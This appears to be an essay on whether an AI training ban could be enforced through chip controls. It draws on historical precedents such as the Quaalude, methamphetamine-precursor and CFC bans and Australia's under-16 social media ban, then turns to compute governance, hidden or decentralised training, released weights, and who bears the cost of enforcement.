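Patients lost little from the ban, since doctors had already begun to prescribe other drugs for insomnia, partly because of Quaalude's bad reputation. Few people therefore had a legitimate reason to object. It is less clear what the illegal users took instead. Some presumably moved to other sedatives or drank more, in which case the ban did less good than the disappearance of Quaaludes suggests.

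Methaqualone remained common in South Africa, where illegal producers kept supplying it, so closing the factories did not make the drug impossible to produce. Closing them seems to have worked in the United States because nobody thought it worthwhile to rebuild the supply there, perhaps because users had other drugs to turn to.

### Methamphetamine and its ingredients

Methamphetamine looked like an even better target. Its usual ingredients, ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, come from large industrial plants, and in the early 2000s The Oregonian's *Unnecessary Epidemic* found that only India, China, Germany and the Czech Republic had them. Frontline reports that when the drug spread on the West Coast in the mid-1980s, Haislip and his colleagues were confident that controlling these chemicals would defeat it as well.

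In 1988 Congress passed a chemical control law that covered ephedrine and pseudoephedrine in bulk powder but not in pills, and producers switched to pills.

In May 1995 the DEA shut down two suppliers that seem to have provided more than half of the ingredients for American methamphetamine. This was probably the largest supply shock ever to an illegal drug market in the United States. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) found that the price of methamphetamine tripled, from about $30 to $100 a gram in California, while its purity fell from 90 to 20 per cent. If the highest price and the lowest purity coincided, the price of a pure gram rose from about $33 to $500.

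People used much less methamphetamine. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by 50 per cent, treatment admissions by 35 per cent, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest by 55 per cent. But the drug's price returned to its original level within four months, and purity and hospital admissions were close to their old levels within eighteen months.

Correctional News' *History Suggests Meth Epidemic is Controllable* quotes a reporter for The Oregonian as saying that crime and addiction both fell when the authorities interrupted supply. Dobkin and Nicosia, however, found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime.

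In 1993, 1996 and 2000, Congress tightened the rules on chemicals used to make methamphetamine. Each time, producers found sources that the rules still didn't cover, according to *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013). Between 2004 and 2006, thirty-five states limited sales of cold medicines containing these chemicals. Because the states acted at different times, the three economists could compare places with and without the limits. They found that the limits reduced the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36 per cent and domestic production by about 25 per cent, but found no evidence of higher prices or lower consumption.

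Imports from Mexico probably made up the difference. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker reached a similar conclusion about laws that required a prescription for these medicines. The laws reduced the number of small laboratories but had no detectable effect on prices. According to a Cato Institute commentary, the cartels switched to a different starting chemical when Mexico restricted pseudoephedrine too. After that, controlling the original ingredients could no longer stop production, because producers could make the drug without them.

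Similar controls were even less successful in the Czech Republic, where many small producers made methamphetamine. *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* reports no clear improvement in public health there and a growing role for organised crime.

Legitimate demand helps explain why American lawmakers kept allowing exemptions. A drug industry representative told The Oregonian that most people who bought these medicines had colds. Shutting the factories would have deprived them of a useful medicine. Many companies switched to the main replacement, phenylephrine, but advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration concluded in 2023 that this decongestant does not work when swallowed. The government could shut down the methaqualone trade much more completely because hardly anyone still needed the drug.

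### CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases once used in refrigerators, air conditioners, aerosol cans and insulating foam. They damage the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. In 1986 the world made about a million tonnes of CFCs. A small number of chemical companies produced most of this, and the largest, DuPont, had about a quarter of the market. Under the Montreal Protocol, an international treaty of 1987, richer countries ended almost all production by January 1996, while developing countries had until 2010.

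The ban on CFCs worked largely because there were legal substitutes. Customers wanted cold food and cool cars and didn't care which gas provided them. Chemical companies developed other refrigerants over several years, so the firms that lost a product had a new one to sell. Some of the replacements also damage ozone, though much less, and many are powerful greenhouse gases, so governments later agreed to phase those down.

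Smugglers sold CFCs to people who could not cheaply switch to a substitute. In the mid-1990s, Americans with older cars needed CFC refrigerant to refill their air conditioning, and converting a car could cost hundreds of dollars. A federal tax and the production ban had made legal CFCs expensive, while factories in developing countries could still legally make them. Estimates of smuggling into the United States reached about 10,000 tonnes a year, a few per cent of what the country had used in 1986. The trade shrank as drivers scrapped their old cars and foreign factories closed.

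Illegal production returned later. In 2018, scientists at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that the amount of CFC-11, a gas used mainly in foam, was falling more slowly than expected. They estimated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter, after 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Other researchers used monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace roughly half of the increase to eastern China, where investigators found foam makers using the gas. The Chinese government acted, and by 2019 global emissions had returned to about their earlier level.

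The illegal producers had hidden their factories, but the gas spread through the atmosphere, where instruments around the world measured it. Scientists still took about six years to notice and report the problem. The ozone layer could tolerate that much leakage, but a ban that a single violation could defeat would need much faster detection. A secret AI training run also would not show up in air samples.

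### Australia's under-16 social media ban

Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required social media companies to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts. Children and parents face no penalty. The eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, has focused on ten platforms, including Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube.

By mid-December the platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, according to eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026). This figure overstates the effect on children, because one child can have several accounts and some accounts were unused. eSafety surveyed 898 parents in January and early February 2026. Among children who had an account on Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat or TikTok before the ban, 64 to 69 per cent still had one, depending on the platform.

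eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) compares the answers that 803 children aged 10 to 15 gave just before the ban with those they gave about three months after it began.

| | Before the ban | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Used Pinterest, which eSafety does not treat as restricted | 16.6% | 21.8% |
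| Parents unaware of their child's social media use | 23.3% | 33.3% |

Use fell less than account ownership partly because people can watch some platforms without logging in. The children were also a few months older in the second survey, and older children tend to use social media more, so the ban's effect may have been somewhat larger than the raw drop.

Independent evidence is no more encouraging. Researchers at the University of Newcastle in Australia followed 408 people aged 12 to 17. Khaama Press' *Kids Are Getting Around Australia’s Social Media Ban* reports that more than 85 per cent of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms after three months, mostly through their own accounts. The researchers found insufficient evidence that the ban had any substantial early effect.

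Most children who kept their accounts did so easily. When eSafety asked why they still had one, about half said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, and 18 per cent said it had estimated their age wrongly. About 37 per cent had listed their age as 16 or over. Fewer had used a VPN or got help from a parent.

The platforms pass most of the tests. They are few, they can't hide, and a new social network usually needs years to attract a large audience. But the ban leaves them in business. A brewery had to stop making beer in 1920, whereas TikTok still serves adults and has to find and remove children, and the better it does this, the more users it loses. A 14-year-old's account is also easy to hide among millions of others.

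Some children moved to services outside the ban, reporting more frequent use of messaging apps and online games. They also reported using Reddit more, which eSafety treats as restricted, so the ban can't explain every change. Parents' support for the ban held steady at about 68 per cent. It is hard to attribute that to substitutes, since most children could still use the original platforms.

Stricter enforcement might change the results considerably. On 19 October 2026 the communications minister, Anika Wells, said she expected legal action against Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to sue Facebook, TikTok for alleged breaches of ban*. The government has also doubled the maximum fine to A$109.2 million. But the law may not survive. Biometric Update's *Australia’s High Court weighs free speech challenge to social media age law* describes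 a case in which Reddit and a campaign group argue that the ban restricts young people's political communication.

### Judging chokepoints by their successes

The table gives a rough verdict on each case.

| Case | Few producers | Slow entry | No substitute for evaders | Hard to hide | What replaced the banned supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | Partly | No | No | No | Stills and imports, within a few years |
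| Methaqualone in the United States | Yes | Mostly | Apparently | Mostly | Other sleeping pills, already on sale |
| Methamphetamine ingredients | Yes | Yes | No | Factories yes, resale no | Less regulated sources within about 18 months, later Mexican production |
| CFCs | Yes | Partly | Yes | The gas yes, factories no | Legal substitutes over several years, plus some smuggling |
| Under-16 social media accounts | Yes | Yes | No | Platforms yes, accounts no | Mostly the same platforms |

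The bans on methaqualone and CFCs lasted, and in both cases most lawful customers had alternatives. Concentrated supply alone achieved less in the 1995 action against methamphetamine, which was very effective for a few months, but enough people still wanted the drug to make new sources profitable.

The ease of banning a product at its source also depends on how much of it goes to lawful uses. Governments could close the methaqualone factories with little harm to lawful users because most of the output fed the illegal trade. Most buyers of cold medicines and AI chips, however, want them for lawful purposes. A government that doesn't want to shut a factory has to track what leaves it, which is harder. A training ban might still have one advantage if customers found existing AI models to be good enough legal substitutes for stronger ones.

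This evidence comes from a handful of cases, several of which are well known because they worked, and people seldom write about chemical controls that had no effect. Dobkin and colleagues warn that the 1995 intervention and Australia's heroin shortage of 2000 were probably the largest and most abrupt reductions in drug supply in any developed country in forty years. They think such cases may be of little use for predicting the effects of ordinary enforcement, because a small shortage may deter only the least addicted users.

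The broader record of American drug policy is much worse. Midgette and Reuter (2024) found that overdose deaths had roughly doubled every eight years over four decades, apparently regardless of changes in policy. That trend doesn't show whether each measure failed, since a fall in deaths from one drug could be hidden by a larger rise in deaths from others. Still, the Quaalude case on its own makes drug control look far more effective than it has usually been.

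Methaqualone and CFCs are enough to establish that a ban enforced on a few suppliers can work, even though they were chosen because they succeeded. But we can't infer from them how often such bans work, and we risk treating the features they share as enough to make a ban succeed. Haislip's prediction about methamphetamine is the nearest thing here to a fair test of the idea, because he made it before knowing the result. Methamphetamine's ingredients came from a few large factories, as methaqualone powder had, so he expected the same strategy to work again. He turned out to be wrong, because Congress exempted the pills and producers found other sources.

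## Whether compute is a chokepoint for AI

People who support a training ban usually want to enforce it by controlling AI chips, because only a few companies can make them. Haislip had a similar plan to control methamphetamine through its ingredients, but it failed when producers found other ingredients. AI developers have no substitute for chips, but they can learn to do more with the ones they have. So compute is a good chokepoint only as long as training a dangerous model takes more chips than anyone could hide.

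### Four properties of compute

Building an AI model takes compute, data, algorithms and skilled people. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is the easiest of these for governments to control, and gives four reasons.

Compute is detectable, because training a leading model takes thousands of chips, which fill a large building and use a lot of electricity. It is excludable, meaning whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. It is quantifiable, since officials can count chips and look up how many operations each performs per second. A few companies dominate several stages of the supply chain, and new ones can't enter quickly.

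The same researchers rated the other inputs, and the finished model, on these four properties.

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Concentrated supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

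A training ban depends mainly on the first column. A use ban would have to control trained models, and a research ban would have to control algorithms and people, so both would be harder to enforce. These ratings are judgements. Concentrated supply is rated "high" because few companies can build a leading model, but once a company publishes the weights, anyone with a copy can make and share more.

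Algorithms are a poor chokepoint because nobody can withdraw an idea once it has been published. Sastry and colleagues give the example of RSA, an encryption method that the US government tried and failed to restrict in the 1970s.

The four properties cover most of what makes a good chokepoint, but they leave out whether evaders can switch to a substitute, as methamphetamine makers did when their ingredients were controlled. Sastry and colleagues accept elsewhere that better algorithms would weaken control over compute, and that some specialised systems could be dangerous while needing little of it.

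### The supply chain in late 2026

According to Sastry and colleagues, Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for data centre GPUs, the most common type of AI chip, in early 2024. Google, Amazon and others have since built more chips of their own design, but nearly all these companies depend on the same manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan. Samsung, Intel and China's SMIC are the main alternatives.

TSMC in turn depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which use light to print the finest patterns on a chip. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells them. Each is about the size of a school bus and costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, and three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make almost all of it.

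*What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, estimates that even an advanced country would probably need over a decade to replicate this supply chain. MIRI wants a ban, so it has a reason to be optimistic about enforcing one. But China's experience supports the estimate. In testimony to Congress in June 2026, David Feith cited forecasts by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that Huawei would make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips that year, compared with 6.89 million for American companies.

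Huawei's share is tiny, but it may still be enough to train a leading model. If a B300 has the computing power of about two and a half H100s, and the chips run at 40 per cent of their top speed (a fairly typical rate for a large training run), Huawei's output for 2026 could perform 5 × 10²⁶ operations in between five weeks and three months. That is roughly the compute xAI used for Grok 4, a leading model of 2025. In practice it would take longer, because Huawei's chips would not all be in one place and many would be used for other work.

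So American control of the supply chain can put China at a large disadvantage but probably can't stop it. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about hardware controls. The controls also have gaps. The US House Select Committee on the CCP found that China was still the largest market for chipmaking equipment despite sales restrictions. An international training ban would avoid this problem if China joined, because the Chinese government has its own power over Huawei and SMIC.

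Ownership of finished chips is also concentrated, though less than their manufacture. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that Google and Meta together owned about a third of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, virtually all the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use belongs to their cloud partners. Inspectors enforcing a training ban would therefore have to watch the owners of large data centres and also find out who was renting from them.

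### Hiding a data centre

A large data centre is much harder to hide than a still. *If Anyone Builds It* says each AI chip uses about as much power as an average American home, so a site with hundreds of thousands of them needs as much as a small city. Satellites can detect the buildings, the power lines and the heat. A government could put its chips inside a mountain and run them on diesel generators, but powering 10,000 chips would take about a tanker truck of fuel every day.

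Most data centres also do work unrelated to AI, so after finding one, inspectors still have to go inside or monitor its chips remotely to learn whether they are training a forbidden model.

Official statistics can also be confusing. The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) reports that China's industry ministry claims 1,882 exaflops of AI computing power, or 1,882 billion billion operations a second. This is more than 6,000 times the total for Chinese machines on the Top500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. The gap is weak evidence of hidden chips, because the ranking lists only machines whose owners submit results, and it tests them on slower, more precise arithmetic. If the ministry counted the 16-bit operations common in AI, its total equals about 1.9 million H100s, close to the roughly 2 million implied by Epoch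 AI's smuggling estimates. So outsiders may know roughly how much compute China has without knowing where all of it is.

### Why a use ban is harder to enforce

All this evidence concerns training. Barnett's contrast between the 10,000 to 100,000 chips that train a model and the few that run it reflects how much arithmetic each task takes. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight in the model for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. The finished model takes about two operations per weight to produce a token. Training on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes as much arithmetic as producing 45 trillion with the finished model, the length of several hundred million novels. An individual user needs far less output than that, and so far fewer chips.

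The main requirement for running a model is enough memory to hold the weights. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so thirteen can hold a one-terabyte model. MIRI's draft agreement would let anyone own up to sixteen without monitoring. Barnett thinks it very likely that a catastrophically dangerous model could run on such a cluster.

Copying the weights is easier still. Over a home connection of one gigabit a second, a terabyte takes a little over two hours.

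A training ban is therefore like the campaign against the factories that made methaqualone powder, while a use ban is like trying to control a drug that users can copy for free. Heroin users have to keep buying, and each purchase gives the police another chance to catch the dealer, but someone who has downloaded a model never needs to contact a supplier again.

Deleting a dangerous model might not solve the problem either. Barnett points out that ordinary training copies the weights onto many chips and saves earlier versions. A developer could keep a copy, and a rival government would have to trust that it hadn't.

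A use ban would work much better on a model that exists only on its developer's servers. The government could order the developer to switch it off, and customers would lose access at once. Sastry and colleagues warn that hackers or employees could steal the weights, after which the people least likely to obey a ban would have the model.

Control over chips also limits how many copies of a model an offender can run. This would help against harms that depend on volume, such as automated fraud aimed at millions of people. It would help less if a model could design a dangerous virus, because a single virus could spread without further use of the model.

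The line between training and running a model may also become less clear. Many recent models give better answers when run for longer on a problem, so an evader might get dangerous abilities from a modest model by running it for a long time. Barnett notes that if this takes a lot of compute, it may be possible only on large clusters, which inspectors would already be watching.

### How better algorithms weaken a limit on chips

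Barnett estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls between threefold and sixtyfold a year. A limit on chips would work for much longer at the low end of that range than at the high end.

Suppose that a dangerous model takes 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train today, about as many as Grok 4. The evader has the permitted sixteen H100s and a year to use them. At their top speed of 990 trillion operations a second each, the chips could in theory perform 5 × 10²³ operations in that time. At 40 per cent of that speed they would perform about 2 × 10²³, so training the model would take 2,500 times as much compute as the evader has.

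If the compute required falls by a factor of r every year, the time until the evader has enough is:

t = ln(2,500) / ln(r)

This comes to about seven years at a threefold annual reduction and just under two years at a sixtyfold one. But MIRI's drafters consider today's models safe enough to leave in use, so a dangerous model might need far more compute than Grok 4. The last column of the table assumes that it would need a hundred times as much as Grok 4 with today's methods. The first row shows what might happen if a research ban greatly slowed progress.

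| Yearly reduction in compute needed | Starting at 5 × 10²⁶ | Starting at 5 × 10²⁸ |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 19 years | 31 years |
| 3-fold | 7 years | 11 years |
| 10-fold | 3.4 years | 5.4 years |
| 60-fold | 1.9 years | 3 years |

The starting points are guesses, since nobody knows how much compute a catastrophically dangerous system would need. They matter less than how fast that requirement falls. Starting with a requirement a hundred times higher adds only about four years if it falls threefold each year, and about one year if it falls sixtyfold.

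The calculation also assumes that the evader gets the best methods as soon as anyone discovers them, which is too generous if companies keep them secret. It assumes that improvements discovered on huge clusters work equally well on sixteen chips. Some may not, and a small cluster might not have enough memory to train a large model, since training takes much more memory than running it. On the other hand, the evader might have more than sixteen chips, or be willing to wait longer than a year.

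Progress also might not be steady, and a completely new way of building AI could suddenly make the compute limit useless. A commenter on thezvi's discussion of Plan A replied to this worry that sudden improvements that work with far less compute than leading models use have been rare. That is somewhat reassuring, but a ban meant to last for decades gives researchers a long time to find one.

### Training spread over many sites

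An evader could also use more chips without putting them all in one place. In ordinary training, thousands of chips work on different batches of text and combine their results after every step. This requires extremely fast connections, which is a large part of why companies put the chips in one building.

Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for many steps, often hundreds, before the sites combine their copies over the internet. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* reports that one version reduces the load on the connection a hundredfold. Other researchers split the model between machines, so that computers with little memory can each work on a part of it.

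In April 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described in his newsletter a model of about 30 billion weights that eighteen contributors were training in America, Australia and northern Europe (Clark 2025). He predicted that a model of 70 to 100 billion weights would be trained this way by December. Fair Observer's *You Don’t Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026) reports that a decentralised network trained a model of 72 billion weights in early 2026, slightly later than Clark had predicted. Clark thinks decentralised training matters for policy because so much AI policy assumes that only a few organisations can gather enough compute.

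Decentralised training projects are further behind the leading companies than their number of weights suggests. Scott Alexander, defending Plan A in Astral Codex Ten, says the largest successful decentralised run reached only about 0.1 per cent of the scale of a leading model, and that it used proper AI chips in different places. TAO Daily's *Anthropic Co-Founder Highlights Covenant AI as Largest Decentralized Training Network* supports this with Clark's figures for the biggest runs, which used 6 × 10²² to 6 × 10²³ operations, about a thousand times fewer than Grok 4. TAO Daily promotes the cryptocurrency network behind some of these projects, so it had no obvious reason to understate their size.

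Though a thousandth of the leading scale, these runs were six to sixty times larger than the level at which MIRI's draft agreement would require official approval. Five unmonitored clusters of sixteen H100s, costing about $2.5 million in all, could together perform 10²⁴ operations, the draft's absolute limit, in a year. Matching Grok 4 would take 2,500 such clusters and more than a billion dollars, even if spreading the work across them caused no loss of efficiency. So decentralised training already threatens a very low limit, but training a leading model this way would be very conspicuous.

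Barnett suggests that governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters as well as their speed, or require the clusters to be smaller. They could also ask internet providers to look for the traffic that training on these clusters produces, though a competent adversary might disguise it. Or they could leave detection to intelligence agencies.

### Phones, laptops and gaming computers

Alexander also reports Plan A's estimate that training one leading model would take 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers, linked together. He concludes that even the Chinese government couldn't do this secretly.

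The percentage seems to depend heavily on the assumptions. By a rough calculation, a network that performs 5 × 10²⁶ operations in a year needs about 16 million devices that each contribute a trillion useful operations a second, or 160 million that each contribute a tenth of that. That is at most a few per cent of the world's several billion phones and computers. Plan A's estimate would make sense for a larger model, a shorter run or greater losses from slow connections. Alexander says such losses make small chips far less useful than their raw speed suggests.

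His conclusion seems right even with the lower number. Criminals have secretly taken over millions of computers before, but many owners would notice if their phone or laptop ran at full power for months.

Consumer hardware will improve, though. Alexander expects the world's total to reach twice its current level in the mid-2030s, or sooner if AI speeds up economic growth. At that point Plan A would cap production through tradable permits, or have companies redesign consumer chips so that the chips can't train AI. Laptops might cost more, but nobody would need a licence for one.

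Ordinary devices are a more immediate problem for a ban on using AI. Hazy Research's *Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference* (2025) estimates that laptops and other devices in American homes and businesses could add 30 to 40 per cent to the country's capacity for running AI. Brookings' *How AI's future will echo the rise of the PC* compares today's data centres to mainframes, which personal computers later displaced for many purposes. Laptops and similar devices run smaller models than data centres do, but controlling AI chips would not help a government ban a model that runs on a laptop.

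### Chips already sold

Inspectors can track new chips from a few factories more easily than old chips, which have already gone to thousands of buyers and, if smuggled, may have no genuine paperwork. Governments may refuse to let rivals inspect military data centres. Governments that expect a ban also have a reason to stockpile chips before it starts.

In his introduction to Plan A, Alexander says its authors think the United States and China could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips. He adds that America could then account for at least 98.5 per cent of China's. The second claim doesn't seem to follow from the plan's numbers. A reader quotes the relevant supplement in the comments on *Additional research for Plan A*, a post by one of the plan's authors. The supplement estimates that China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute without America getting clear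 evidence of it. If China has about 9 per cent of that compute, as Epoch AI's smuggling figures imply, the upper estimate is about 15 per cent of China's share.

Even a small percentage can be a lot of chips. The same reader puts the median estimate for the secret project at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, although the post's author replies that this is before allowing for the chance of detection. At 40 per cent of top speed, that many chips could perform 5 × 10²⁶ operations in about ten days. A hidden project of this size could exceed almost any proposed limit on training.

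Plan A estimates that a secret project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, and the team hopes to have solved alignment by then. To keep the secret project behind, Plan A would let monitored companies use more and more compute but would hold back improvements in algorithms, because a hidden project can pick up a new algorithm from others but can't easily get more chips. According to the post, the team disagreed about how to model secret projects and remains quite uncertain. The estimate also depends on starting early, because a secret project would be more dangerous if AI could already do much of the research.

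Hidden chips wear out, unlike hidden copies of a model. Epoch AI puts their typical lifespan at three to six years, so the secret stock would shrink if no new chips leaked after a ban began. But hidden chips could last longer than that, because many owners replace chips when faster ones are available, and somebody who couldn't buy new chips would keep the old ones for as long as they worked.

### Released weights

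Most of these problems develop gradually, which gives governments time to respond, but publishing a model's weights changes the situation in a day. If thousands of people download a dangerous model, a government that relied on a training ban also needs a use ban, with all the difficulties that involves.

Safeguards don't help much, because anyone with the weights can change how the model behaves using far less compute than the original training took. Other people can compress the model to run on cheaper hardware. If only a small group received the weights, the authorities might step in before the weights spread, but Barnett thinks it would be extremely hard to verify that nobody had made another copy.

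Governments can best prevent this by stopping developers before they publish a model's weights. Alexander notes that most open-weight models come from a few Chinese technology companies. He thinks an American rule against offering these models to customers would achieve little, but a Chinese rule against producing them would work. He wrote in July 2026 that, on current trends, open models would match Anthropic's Fable and Mythos within six to twelve months, so governments may not have long to decide.

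The market could also limit the release of open-weight models. According to Alexander, recent ones cost more than $100 million to train. He doubts that companies will still give leading models away if training one costs $10 billion in 2030.

People value open-weight models partly because no company or government can take them away or censor them, and a ban on new ones would weaken that protection. Plan A tries to preserve it by making companies publish their methods, so that any company with enough compute can build something similar. It predicts that by 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries will each have at least a quarter of the leader's compute. Alexander, who supports the plan, worries that a real government would ban open weights without requiring companies to publish their methods.

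### Lower limits, chip tracking and research bans

The simplest response to better algorithms is to keep lowering the compute limit. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a panel of experts revise it regularly. The panel would watch for models that matched earlier ones on a broad set of tests with less compute, and lower the limit accordingly. The European Union's AI Act already lets the European Commission change its compute thresholds without a full vote in the European Parliament.

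A lower limit affects more people who aren't doing anything dangerous. At first it would restrict a handful of AI companies, but later also universities, hospitals and small businesses. The limit also can't keep falling forever. Once sixteen H100s were enough to train a dangerous model, a single one would be enough about two and a half years later if the compute needed fell threefold each year, or about eight months later if it fell sixtyfold. Barnett thinks controlling compute would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics card were enough. By then a training ban would have the same problem as a use ban, because officials would have to look for the equipment in people's homes.

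Better chip tracking would make hidden clusters rarer. Barnett wants new chips to include a tamper-resistant device that confirms their location and stops them from working if it can't. He would also limit chip purchases by small buyers and have them rent from large data centres instead. In April 2026 the US Congress was considering the Chip Security Act, which would require companies to verify where exported chips are. These measures would not add tracking devices to the millions of chips already in use.

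Alexander's rough guess is that Plan A's rules would raise chip prices by a few per cent and move chipmaking from the 50th percentile of American industries for regulatory burden to about the 95th. A chip expert he asked expected a larger rise, from the 20th percentile to the 95th. Sastry and colleagues are more worried about privacy, leaks of commercial secrets and the power such a system would give whoever ran it. They recommend leaving small-scale computing alone, which is hard to reconcile with a limit that has to fall every year.

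Tracking also fails if governments don't trust the monitoring equipment. Barnett says that as a last resort, governments could disconnect the chips and let rivals check that the power was off. Anyone who relied on AI systems running in those data centres would then lose access to them, so a ban on training would become a ban on use for them too.

Lower limits and better tracking deal with the effects of algorithmic progress, while a research ban is meant to slow the progress itself. In the table above, cutting it from threefold to 1.5-fold a year extends the time from 7 to 19 years. Barnett thinks governments would need some restriction on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

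A research ban would take away some of scientists' freedom to study and publish, and everyone else would lose any useful discoveries they would have made. It would also require officials who can tell forbidden research from permitted research, and a way to police researchers. *If Anyone Builds It* estimates that hundreds or low thousands of people have the necessary skills, based on the staff of top AI companies, but acknowledges that a cautious count could be much higher, since the world has tens of millions of software engineers. The number of people would matter much less if AI systems learned to do the research themselves. Anyone with a copy of such a system and enough chips to run it could then look for better algorithms without hiring scientists.

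## What enforcement costs, and on whom it falls

In his July 2026 Astral Codex Ten post defending Plan A's chip rules, Scott Alexander separates the direct cost of a ban from the indirect costs of enforcement and evasion. The direct cost of banning cocaine is that people who enjoy it can't get it. The indirect costs include police raids without warning, stop-and-frisk searches, sniffer dogs at airports, and the cartels that live off the illegal trade.

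One cost can be high while the other is low. Italy's block on ChatGPT had hardly any indirect cost, because nobody tried to catch the people who got round it. Under Prohibition, liquor became easier to find as bootleggers got organised, but the federal Prohibition agency's yearly budget grew from about $4 million to about $13 million during the 1920s. In the thirty-city study that Thornton cites for the Cato Institute, police spending rose 11.4 per cent between 1920 and 1921, and arrests for breaking the Prohibition laws rose 102 per cent. Some of that jump was probably because enforcement was only getting started.

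### What counts as selective enforcement

Selective enforcement means applying a general law to only some of the people who break it. It is easy to confuse with a lawful exemption. The Volstead Act allowed doctors with permits to prescribe whisky, so police who left those doctors alone in 1925 were not enforcing the law selectively. Exemptions can also be unfair. The one for liquor bought before the ban mostly helped people rich enough to fill a cellar. But legislators have to write an exemption down, so voters can see it and object.

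Offenders may also escape because there are too few police officers. The federal government began Prohibition with about 1,500 agents for 106 million people, so most bootleggers would have escaped even if the agents had been fair. If every bootlegger had the same 5 per cent chance of arrest, enforcement would be weak but not selective. It would be selective if a man selling whisky on the street had a 20 per cent chance of arrest and a hotel selling the same whisky had 1 per cent.

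### Why police enforce vice laws where it is cheap

Buyers of illegal drink or drugs seldom report the seller, so the police must decide for themselves where to look. The American legal scholar William Stuntz argued in "Self-Defeating Crimes" (2000) that police tend to look where enforcement takes few resources.

Suppose an arrest at an open-air drug market takes ten hours of police work, and an arrest for a sale in a private flat takes a hundred because officers need an informer, a warrant and weeks of watching. A squad with 1,000 hours can make a hundred arrests on the street or ten indoors, so a police chief who wants more arrests will send it to the street. Poor people are more likely to buy and sell outdoors, so the squad will mostly arrest poor people even if none of its officers is prejudiced.

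Stuntz thought this pattern made vice laws self-defeating. Legislators pass them partly to tell the public that something is wrong. But people who see the police arrest cocaine buyers in one neighbourhood and leave them alone in another may conclude that the law is really aimed at the first neighbourhood, and stop taking its moral message seriously.

Police probably have reasons besides low cost to focus on street markets. These markets bring noise and violence, and the people who live nearby often ask the police to act. When they do, the police have a good reason to treat a street dealer differently from one who sells quietly to friends, though both dealers' buyers have done the same thing.

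Prosecutors can also charge a crime that is easier to prove. A jury convicted Al Capone, the Chicago gangster, of tax evasion in 1931, although the government was after him for bootlegging and violence. Richman and Stuntz, in *Al Capone's Revenge*, call this pretextual prosecution. They argue that it harms the public as well as the defendant, because voters can't judge how well officials are dealing with a crime if the charges are always for a different one.

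### Whom Prohibition agents arrested

The Harvard historian Lisa McGirr, author of *The War on Alcohol*, thinks the familiar stories about speakeasies and bathtub gin have hidden how harsh Prohibition was for some people. In an interview published by Bunk, she agrees that enforcement was flawed and selective, but says it was also "very, very real", especially for poor people, immigrants and African Americans.

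According to a book review published by S-USIH, a society of American intellectual historians, federal investigators systematically targeted small sellers, who tended to be working-class members of ethnic minorities. Wealthier offenders could bribe their way out of trouble, so the poor were more likely to go to prison.

McGirr told a Carnegie Council (2019) podcast that the Ku Klux Klan enforced Prohibition in some places. In Williamson County, Illinois, Klansmen working with federal agents raided the homes of Italian immigrants in 1923 and 1924.

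Stuntz's theory could explain why agents arrested small sellers, who were easier to catch and less able to pay bribes, but not why the Klan chose Italians. Arrest figures alone don't show whether agents were going after easy targets or acting on prejudice, since both can lead to the same arrests. The two causes can also reinforce each other. The Common Reader's *Racism Runs Dry*, another review of McGirr, points out that white officials already associated immigrants and black Americans with crime, and that selective arrests seemed to prove them right.

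Kirkus Reviews considers the growth of federal policing and surveillance the most important part of McGirr's account. The Supreme Court contributed to that growth by expanding police search powers. *Carroll v. United States* (1925), a case about two bootleggers on a Michigan highway, let officers search a car without a warrant if they had good reason to think it held contraband. *Olmstead v. United States* (1928) let federal agents tap a Seattle bootlegger's phone lines without a warrant. The Court overturned the wiretap ruling in 1967, but police still rely on the one about cars.

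### Cannabis arrests and cocaine sentences

American police made about 660,000 arrests for cannabis offences in 2018, more than 90 per cent of them for possession. The American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns for legalization, calculated that black Americans were 3.6 times as likely as white Americans to be arrested for possessing cannabis that year, although surveys find that the two groups use it at similar rates.

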